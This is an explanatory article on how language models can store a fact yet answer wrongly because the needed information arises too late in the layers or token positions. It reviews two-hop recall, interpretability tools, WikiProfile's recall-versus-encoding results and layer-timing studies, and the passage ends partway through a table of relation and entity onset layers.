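# Language model errors caused by the timing of internal computation rather than by missing knowledge

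## How a language model computes an answer, and what can come too late

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. During training, it stores many facts in its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. A model can answer a factual question incorrectly even when the fact is in its weights, although people usually take a wrong answer as a sign that the fact is missing. Sometimes this happens because the model computes a piece of information it needs too late for the remaining steps of the computation to use it.

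Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two facts in sequence, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is its bridge entity. For *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from the public database Wikidata. They looked for cases where a model completed both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly but failed on the combined prompt. All six models they examined had such cases, and they kept samples of 202 to 595 per model for study. Because the model could produce each fact separately in these cases, the fault must lie somewhere in how it combines them.

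### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. The models in the study by Biran and colleagues have between 32 and 80 layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer, and a forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. At the end of the pass, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each pass yields one token, so to write more, the model appends that token to the input and runs again.

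Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over the positions it may look at, and brings in a mixture of what they hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. Write h(i, l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l, and a and m for what attention and the MLP contribute. In the formulation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the update is then:

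h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Attention computes a(i, l) from h(1, l−1) up to h(i, l−1), and the MLP computes m(i, l) from a(i, l) and h(i, l−1). Attention cannot use positions after i because the causal mask sets their attention scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

The hidden state at position i and layer l depends only on the hidden states at layer l−1 for positions up to i. A result that first appears at position j and layer l can therefore influence only layers above l, at position j and later positions. This means a result can come too late to be used because it appears at too high a layer or at too late a position.

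A model can compute an intermediate result in too late a layer to use it. Suppose the state at "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon only at layer 20 of 32, while the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in layers 5 to 15. Those layers have already run, so the model can't use them to get from Lennon to Ono. Biran and colleagues say that such a model "runs out" of layers.

Information can also come too late in the prompt. If a long list of records comes before the question about them, the model computes the hidden states for the records without access to the question. Later positions can use those states, but the model never revises them.

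Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the limit on depth in small models in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. The lower layers of a transformer cannot use what higher layers have already computed at earlier positions, so they built a variant in which every layer can. On a task of tracking three variables through 100 simple program statements, the ordinary transformer reached 33.7 percent accuracy and the variant 99.1 percent. Doubling the ordinary model from four to eight layers raised its accuracy only to 47.4 percent. They argue that each update leaves the variable's current value one layer further up, until no layers remain. These were tiny models trained for the purpose, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial system would perform, but the same restriction applies to ordinary transformers of any size.

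Writing out an intermediate result makes it available to earlier layers. Once the model has written "John Lennon", those tokens are part of the input, and every layer can work on them. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat written reasoning as the only route from later layers to earlier ones in a standard transformer. Without it, a path of computation can go up through the layers or forward along the tokens, but never back down. They measure the longest such path in elementary operations, and their upper bounds run from 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they analyzed to 11,662 for the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes this length as proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. Some other architectures avoid this limit, such as recurrent networks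 and models that feed their last hidden state back in as the next input. A standard transformer feeds back only the chosen token, not the rest of the hidden state. To answer without written reasoning, it has to complete both hops before the computation reaches the last layer.

### How a stored fact reaches the output

In the standard account of recall, early layers add facts about the subject at the subject's position, and attention in later layers copies the requested fact to the last position. This account comes from Meng and colleagues and from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023).

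Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring a single hidden state to its value from the run without noise. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at a second site, in the last layers at the end of the prompt.

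Geva and colleagues filled in the steps between the two sites. They took the 50 tokens that the subject's hidden state pointed to most strongly and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the middle and upper layers, the share was close to half. Switching off a run of early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent. Meanwhile, information about the relation (such as "is owned by") reaches the last position, where attention extracts the matching attribute from the subject's enriched hidden state. For 68.2 percent of the queries, at least one attention update to the last position had the model's final answer as its top token.

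One of their experiments comes close to producing a timing failure on purpose. They fed the later attention sublayters subject states from early layers, before the enrichment had happened, and the extraction rate fell by up to 50 percent. The subject was correct and the weights were unchanged, but the subject's vector did not yet contain the enriched information that attention normally extracts.

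Both studies worked with older GPT models, and Geva and colleagues looked only at queries the models answered correctly. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in models based on Qwen the earliest attention sublayers contributed more than the MLPs. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, changed the part of the hidden state that specifies which country a question is about. In a Qwen model, that part was readable and growing stronger before changing it began to alter the fact that later layers formed. Gemma showed a partly overlapping profile, and Llama had no sustained stretch of layers where such changes had an effect. The sequence of building up the subject and then reading from it is therefore a fair guide, but researchers have to locate these stages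 in a particular model before they can call a result late in it.

### Instruments for dating a result

The simplest way to look inside a forward pass is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate hidden state, as though that state were the final one, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on several other models. For two of them, the top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. One reason is that different layers represent the same feature differently, which their tuned lens corrects for with a learned translation for each layer. If "Lennon" tops the list at layer 12, something in that state points to Lennon. The same information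 may already be present at earlier layers in a form that the projection misses, so the method tends to place results at later layers than where they first appear.

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states with known labels, for example to identify a country's continent. High accuracy shows that a simple readout can recover the information. But the probe also learns during its own training, and it can rely on a correlate of the property being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe that uses word frequency instead of part of speech. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for counting an answer as present. The readout must recover the answer and flip when a minimally altered prompt reverses that answer, and matched control readouts must stay at chance.

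Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets the model to describe a hidden state in words by copying the state into a second forward pass on a different prompt. Biran and colleagues used a prompt of short descriptions that began "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ended in a placeholder, and they put the copied state at the placeholder's position. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, they count the state as encoding Lennon. The method needs no training data, and it found bridge entities in early layers where vocabulary projection did not rank them among its top tokens. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the second pass can add information. If a state held only "performer of Imagine", later layers of the second pass might work out that this is Lennon, and the model would then seem to have identified him earlier than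 it did. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to take this concern seriously. On six categories of facts used to evaluate such methods, a Llama model that was given only the text of the prompt, and no hidden states, averaged 0.64, against 0.38 for Patchscopes.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state during a forward pass with one from elsewhere and measures how the output changes. The noise-and-restore experiment of Meng and colleagues is an example. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of the patch determines what it tests. Putting a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behavior, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation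 Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and measures success, and suggests that some corruptions may cause a model to behave in ways it otherwise would not. The variant most directly relevant to timing is back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same prompt.

Attention knockout uses the mask to stop information from passing directly between two chosen positions at chosen layers, by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking it from attending to the other words of the prompt reduced the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and did so at earlier layers. These results show which positions information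 has to travel between, but only roughly at which layers, because it may already have crossed at an earlier layer. To limit this problem, the experimenters block several consecutive layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and seven in the two-hop study.

### Readable is not the same as used

Projection, probes and Patchscopes all show what someone can read out of a hidden state. Whether the model itself makes use of it is a separate matter. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets. A probe could recover the depth of nesting, yet removing that information from the hidden state cost no accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Masking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.014 for a random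 link. (Other interventions in the same work suggest that attention does draw on the depth signal when choosing where to look, so even here "unused" is a little too strong.)

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found a similar gap in language models of up to 12 billion parameters. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from early in training, but pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The intervention was deliberately weak and applied at one site, so the model may still use the variable in some other form.

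*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, a probe could read the count from final-layer states that no longer affected the prediction, but recovered little from middle-layer states that changed the prediction. A fact that appears in a late layer may be correct and readable by a probe but have no effect on the answer.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

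A fact counts as encoded if some test shows that the model's weights store it, even if ordinary questions don't elicit it. A wrong answer about an encoded fact is an access failure. A timing failure is an access failure that occurs because needed information becomes available at a layer or token position too late for the model to use it. Any given error also has three other possible explanations.

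| Cause | In the "Imagine" question | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | The weights hold no link from Lennon to Ono | No wording, hint or written reasoning brings the fact out |
| Stored but not cued | The link exists, but this wording never sets off the lookup | Another wording works, and the needed information appears nowhere in the failed run |
| Stored but late | Lennon emerges after the layers or positions that could have used him | The information appears in the failed run, and making it available sooner repairs the answer |
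| Available but overridden or withheld | Ono is at hand in time, but a rival answer wins or training has taught the model to hold back | The answer is present early enough to count, and weakening the rival or the restraint releases it |

The last two are easy to confuse. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using trials where a model had picked the wrong candidate. In one setting, the probe recovered the correct value 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times chance. The paper describes this information as present but not used, which most naturally suggests an override. A timing error is also possible, because a final-layer probe does not show when the value arrived. The value may have been present since the middle layers and been outweighed, or it may have emerged only near the top, in which case the error could be one of timing. Distinguishing the two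 requires layer-by-layer measurements.

A late answer alone also doesn't show that timing caused an error. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured the layer at which models settle on a prediction and compared it with whether the prediction was wrong. Across models and datasets, 97 percent of the correlations were positive, but 80 percent were below 0.3, so wrong answers tend to settle only slightly later. A model may also not settle until the last layers because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

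A convincing case for a timing failure must therefore show that the model encodes the fact, and that the needed information appears in the failed run but later than in comparable runs that succeed. The decisive test is an intervention that changes when the information is available and adds nothing else. Back-patching suits this test because everything it inserts comes from the same prompt. The intervention should correct the answer, while equally large changes with unrelated content should not. Letting the model write out its reasoning often corrects the answer too, but this is weaker evidence. The written words bring a late result back to the first layer, but they also add new cues, so the correction is equally consistent with the question having failed to cue the fact.

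## Testing whether a wrong answer hides a stored fact

One way to test whether a model stores a fact it got wrong is to ask again under easier conditions and see if it answers correctly. This needs no access to the model's weights, so it works on commercial systems. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way. In the title, "empty shelves" are facts a model never stored, and "lost keys" are facts it stored but cannot retrieve.

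### Ten questions about each fact

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two entities in a passage: a subject, which the passage mentions first, and an object, which comes later. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The benchmark asks ten questions about it:

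- Two questions test whether the model stores the fact. One supplies the article's text up to the word "bassist" and leaves the model to continue. The other supplies the same text and then asks for the bassist's name, because a model trained to chat may continue an article in some other reasonable way. The answer does not appear in the text.
- Four questions test whether the model can produce the fact without the article. Two ask who the bassist was, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the others. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in conversational English.
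- The last four turn those questions into multiple choice, with three plausible wrong options.

An automated pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and filtered the questions. It started from 10,000 Wikipedia pages and picked 33,709 candidate answers, of which 12,031 passed its checks. From a sample of 5,000, it removed any fact if a web search showed that one of its questions was ambiguous or had several answers. Calderon and colleagues then examined 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them as badly constructed.

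Each model answered every question eight times, which for all 13 models came to about 4.5 million answers. They did this both with and without thinking, meaning reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A grading model marked each answer. Write c for the number of correct answers to question q and i for the number of incorrect ones, leaving out answers that the grader could not clearly mark as either. The grade of the question is:

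g(q) = c / (c + i)

Let E(f) be the two storage questions about a fact f, and Q(f) the four questions that come without the article. The definitions are then:

- The model encodes f if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E(f).
- The model knows f if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q(f).

Calderon and colleagues use different standards for encoding and knowledge because one success in a favorable context is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas usable knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. They always measure encoding with the model's thinking turned off, since a model that reasons first might work the answer out from other facts. They measure knowledge both with and without thinking, and use the results to sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models they tested and for the largest and smallest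 versions of Google's open model Gemma 3.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
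| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As defined here, a recall failure and a fact known only with thinking both involve an access failure when the model has to answer immediately. In the last profile, the model may have inferred the answer by luck, or the two storage questions may have missed a stored fact.

### What the models stored and what they could produce

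GPT-5 encoded 95 percent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7 percent of all facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8 percent. With thinking, these failures fell to 11 to 12 percent. GPT-5.2 encoded somewhat fewer facts, but recall failures still made up more than 70 percent of the facts it did not know.

These storage figures are high partly because of the choice of facts. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training data, and Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have stored. The results could be quite different for company records or specialist literature.

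In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 percent of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Recall failures rose from 13 percent to a peak of 33 percent at 12 billion, then barely changed. Calderon and colleagues conclude from these totals that scaling up a model improves what it stores more than what it can access. Access also improved, however. Dividing direct recall by encoding shows that the smallest Gemma model could directly recall about 6 percent of the facts it encoded, and the largest about 47 percent. Recall failures still rose because the larger models encoded so many more facts.

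Models had more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues used page views to estimate how often a fact occurs in training data, and compared facts from the least visited fifth of pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Ten of the 13 models, all but the three smaller Gemma models, had a larger gap in recall than in encoding. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors on rare facts to limited capacity, but if that were the cause, the gap in encoding would be large as well.

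In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 percent of the facts it did not encode. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues take these results as a sign that thinking mostly helps a model reach what it has already stored.

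Calderon and colleagues ran 104 significance tests comparing article-like questions with conversational ones, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant effect of wording after correcting for the number of tests. But the tests compared overall success rates. If a change in wording made a model miss some facts it had recalled and recall about as many it had missed, the rates would still match. The result also covers only two careful, unambiguous phrasings of each question.

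### How much of the gap the definitions create

Requiring one success for encoding and four for knowledge produces a gap even when a model can access the fact equally well in both settings. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and the outcomes are independent. It will pass at least one of two storage questions 99 percent of the time but all four knowledge questions only 66 percent of the time (0.9 to the fourth power), a gap of 33 points. The actual gap for GPT-5 was 33.5 points.

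The same arithmetic can reproduce the result for rare facts. If the chance of passing each question is 96 percent for popular facts and 89 percent for rare ones, the expected gap is about 1 point in encoding and about 22 points in recall, close to Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap of 21 points. So a small encoding gap alongside a large recall gap does not establish that rare facts are stored as well as popular ones.

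Independence is too strong an assumption, because a model's answers to questions about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together. If they always were, requiring all four to be right would not lower the pass rate. The real effect lies somewhere between these extremes. GPT-5 passed both direct questions, which ask for the same entity as the storage questions, for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded. By this easier standard, it could not recall about 17 percent of its encoded facts, which is about half the roughly 35 percent it missed when it also had to answer in the reverse direction.

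In the most relevant of their robustness checks, Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other pass marks, up to 0.99. With eight answers per question, a pass mark of 0.99 requires every answer the grader could mark to be correct. Even then, the leading models encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10 percent of facts were known only with thinking. The encoding figures are therefore unlikely to come from lucky answers close to the pass mark. However, the imbalance between "at least one" and "all four" remains at every pass mark. If anything, a stricter pass mark makes the four-question requirement harder to meet, and recall failures did become relatively more important.

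The other checks deal with measurement error. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2 percent of 4,160 answers. Resampling showed that with eight answers per question, the share of facts above the threshold was stable to within about half a percentage point. The profiles of the strongest models hardly changed when partly correct answers were treated differently.

A model might also use the article text, which averages 116 words, to guess a fact that it never stored. To prevent this, the pipeline was designed to reject answers that a reader could infer. Its instructions reject "Iran", for instance, as a completion for a passage on the Strait of Hormuz that also gives the strait's Persian name. But they accept Vincent Price as the answer to a passage on the song "Thriller" that mentions a spoken part by a "horror actor", which leaves fairly few candidates. The filter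 relied on a language model's judgment of what is guessable, and a stronger model may be able to guess answers that the filter accepted.

The small model Gemma 3 1B reached the encoding standard for only 14 percent of the facts when given the same passages, which suggests that most passages do not give the answer away. A more direct control would use passages about invented people or about events after a model's training ended. Any correct answers would have to come from the passage, so an evaluator could use that success rate to correct the encoding figure.

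Between guessing and recall, a model may store a fact weakly, so that it produces the fact only when the context rules out most of the alternatives. Whether such a fact counts as stored depends partly on the definition. WikiProfile counts it as encoded, and it is more likely than an entirely missing fact to become available with thinking. We would therefore expect the large difference in recovery between encoded and non-encoded facts both if storage came in degrees and if models had many firmly stored facts that they could not reach.

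### Recall and recognition

Psychologists distinguish recalling something from recognizing it. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a short account of the same project, Calderon and Yona (2026) apply the distinction to language models. For a model, recall means retrieving a stored fact without outside cues, and recognition means picking it out from alternatives. People often recognize a name they couldn't have produced. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person may even be sure of knowing a word and remember its first letter, but still be unable to say it.

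The multiple-choice questions in WikiProfile test recognition. Across the eight attempts, the correct option appears in each of the four positions twice, so a model that always picks the same letter gets only a quarter right. Their clearest use is with reversed facts, where models often recognized answers they could not generate. Recognition is easier than recall, though, because a model can rule out the wrong options. A correct choice shows only that the model can tell the answer from three others.

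Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English trivia and search questions. For answers longer than one token, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Starting the reply with a random token instead lowered accuracy in every model.

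The first token also reveals part of the answer, so a correction alone doesn't show that the model had the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore took correct first tokens that were not among the model's top candidates and compared each with a wrong first token of the same answer type to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently. For most of the errors that the cue fixed, the models could also reach the right answer by reasoning without the cue.

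The cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third when that token ranked below the top thousand. Again, the difference between stored and missing facts looks more like a matter of degree than a clean division. Sok and colleagues locate these failures at the first answer token, where the wrong choice becomes visible, but the computation may have gone wrong at any earlier layer or position.

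### Ranking answers from hidden states

A different approach skips the model's output and looks for knowledge inside it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. They pair every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one, and a scoring method S gives each candidate a number. The degree of knowledge is then:

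K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs)

K equals 1, defined as perfect knowledge, when every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. An external score may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may use its hidden states. Under this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

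One study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. These relations have many possible answers, which makes guessing difficult. For every question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from each model as candidates and added the correct answer from the database if the model had not produced it.

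The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is right. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the hidden state after the model processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each.

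Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly by default, and for each one they sampled answers at a high temperature until the model also produced a wrong one. If the right answers had come mostly from questions the model knew and the wrong answers from questions it did not, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows a topic, which would not help it choose between answers to the same question.

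The probe gave a higher K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Asking the model to judge a proposed answer was the best external method throughout, so models can recognize some correct answers that they fail to generate.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. For 7.2 percent of the questions, the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent, and no other correct wording had turned up.

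These answers would have raised accuracy if the models had generated them. The models' default answers were right 21.2 percent of the time on average, and letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7 percent. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing correct answers to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0 percent. This last test is useful only for diagnosis, because someone has to know the correct answer to add it.

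### Could the probe be supplying the knowledge?

The probe in *Inside-Out* may owe part of its success to what it learned during its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes checking for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task that it can solve only by learning the task itself. A probe is selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control. Small neural networks, which were popular as probes, had low selectivity.

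Gekhman and colleagues partly address the concern that a probe might add the missing fact itself. Their probe is linear, which limits what it can learn, and they removed overlapping facts from the training questions. Halving the training set hardly affected performance. A linear probe trained on other people's marriages cannot contain the name of a particular person's spouse, so it is very unlikely to supply that name.

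The probe could still add a general rule about what correct answers look like. One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The probe ranked the correct answers "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1, while the generation probability ranked only 3 of the 8 correct-wrong pairs correctly. But a rule that favors answers repeating a word from the question would also get all 8 pairs right. The training data may encourage such rules, because the correct answers were the model's default outputs and matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, so the two groups could differ in style as well as truth.

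Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that this is a practical problem. In the usual setting, where a probe predicts whether a model's generated answers are correct, they found that ten features of the visible answer text did at least as well as hidden-state probes. They did not rerun Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, which compares answers to the same question and is harder to solve with surface features. Still, a text-only classifier trained on the same answers would be a sensible baseline for any claim of hidden knowledge.

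Their main experiment gives another reason to check the output before probing the model's internal state. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from stated premises. Half did, and the model said "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them nearly as well, with a score of 0.89. The model favored "yes" so strongly that this difference never crossed the cutoff for answering "no". Shifting the cutoff by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

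A constant bias of this kind cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. But the experiment shows how an access failure can happen without a timing failure. The hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions by the middle layers, and the distinction was still present in the output, but it was too weak to overcome the bias toward "yes".

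### Why the fact stayed out of reach

Neither approach shows why a model fails to use a fact it stores. In WikiProfile, the storage questions include a passage of text that the other questions lack. The passage provides extra cues and resembles the text in which the model probably learned the fact. It also gives the model many more token positions at which to build up information about the subject before the question. If the model succeeds with the passage and fails without it, the failure could be due to a missing cue, a result computed too late, or a stronger competing answer.

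Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, suggest another explanation for recall failures, unrelated to timing. A model may learn the same fact separately for each format in which it appears, so it could have a version it can use in encyclopedia text but none it can use to answer questions. They cite the WikiProfile results as a possible example. If they are right, some recall failures are closer to missing knowledge than the word "encoded" suggests, because the model never formed the link it needs to answer the question.

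Howe and Wingate's own evidence comes from small models of 35 million parameters, which they trained on facts about 15,000 invented people. They presented the same facts as biographies and as questions with answers. A model that saw only biographies learned to complete 83.8 percent of the facts in that format. When the training data included both formats, the figure dropped to 18.8 percent, although the model answered nearly all the questions correctly. Storing the facts in one format left less room for the other instead of reinforcing it. Howe and Wingate do not claim that large models behave the same way.

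The probe in *Inside-Out* gives limited evidence about timing because it reads the hidden state after the model has been given a candidate answer, so it measures recognition. A model that processes "Volvo Buses" right after the question may easily connect the two, even if "Volvo Buses" was not present at any layer when the model had only the question and answered "BMW". Gekhman and colleagues also chose the probe's layer for its accuracy on a separate set of questions, so the choice of layer doesn't show when the information first appeared. A test of timing would need measurements from the failed run itself, with no candidate in the prompt.

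## When a single stored fact becomes usable inside the model

Researchers can call a result late only if they know when it normally arrives. The simplest case is a question about one fact, such as "On which continent is Kenya located?" In the standard account of recall, the model builds up information about Kenya at the word "Kenya" and later retrieves the answer from there at the last position of the prompt. Three studies from 2026 identify the layers where these events occur by changing hidden states partway through a forward pass. They used facts that the models can generally recall, so their results describe normal timing rather than timing failures.

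### Processing the name

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how much processing a name needs before the model can answer a question about it. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), they took 2,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Their first intervention, the lock, takes the hidden state at the name after layer ℓ and copies it into every higher layer at that position. The name then gets no further processing, while the rest of the model runs as usual. If M(P) is the model's answer to prompt P, the layer at which the name is ready is:

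ℓ_attr = the smallest ℓ for which M(P, with the name locked at ℓ) = M(P)

On average, 4.61 layers in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen had to process the name, which is less than a quarter of the layers. Some facts required 15 or even 20.

A successful lock shows that the state is sufficient, but not that it already contains "German", since later positions may still help produce the answer. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found signs that the correct sport had reached the words after the name before the last position read it.

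To find out which early layers are necessary, Hochman and colleagues ran the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Merkel and used the resulting states in the layers they wanted to skip. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it did not need Merkel's state at those layers. In their illustration, Merkel's starting vector can skip straight to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and the result can then skip to layer 8. At least one layer could be skipped for 33.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 78.6 percent in Qwen. Most facts still needed several layers, so no single layer supplied the answer.

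The finished state also has to stay in place. When Hochman and colleagues overwrote it with the other person's state immediately after the last necessary layer, both models lost the correct answer more than 99 percent of the time. But the finished state alone was often not enough. When all the earlier layers held the wrong person's state, supplying the finished state to every later layer still failed for 44.5 percent of the facts in Llama and 56 percent in Qwen. In those cases, later positions must already have received necessary information from the name at an earlier layer.

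In a side experiment, they applied Patchscopes to the states along these paths. It recovered the entity's full name for only 12.9 percent of the main paths in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen, even though the same paths were good enough to produce the right answer. An entity can therefore be usable well before Patchscopes detects it, or without Patchscopes ever detecting it.

### The relation first, then the entity

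The model's internal state for Kenya may be ready early, but the model has to produce the answer at the last position. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured when the relation (such as "capital of") and the entity (such as France) each begin to control the output there. It tested four models on eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, official languages, plurals and chemical symbols, but not continents.

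Each test copies the last position's hidden state from one prompt, the donor, into the same layer of another prompt, the receiver. Suppose the receiver is "The capital of France is". If the donor asks for the official language of France and the output changes to "French", the relation has transferred. If the donor asks for the capital of Japan and the output changes to "Tokyo", the entity has transferred. Write s(ℓ) for the share of successful transfers at layer ℓ. Agarwal tested every second layer and defined onset as:

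onset = the first tested ℓ for which s(ℓ) > 0.4 and s(ℓ+2) > 0.4

Requiring two tested layers in a row prevents a single spike from counting as an onset. The table gives the onsets, along with the gap between them at this threshold and two others.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap at 0.4 | Gap at 0.2 | Gap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
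| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

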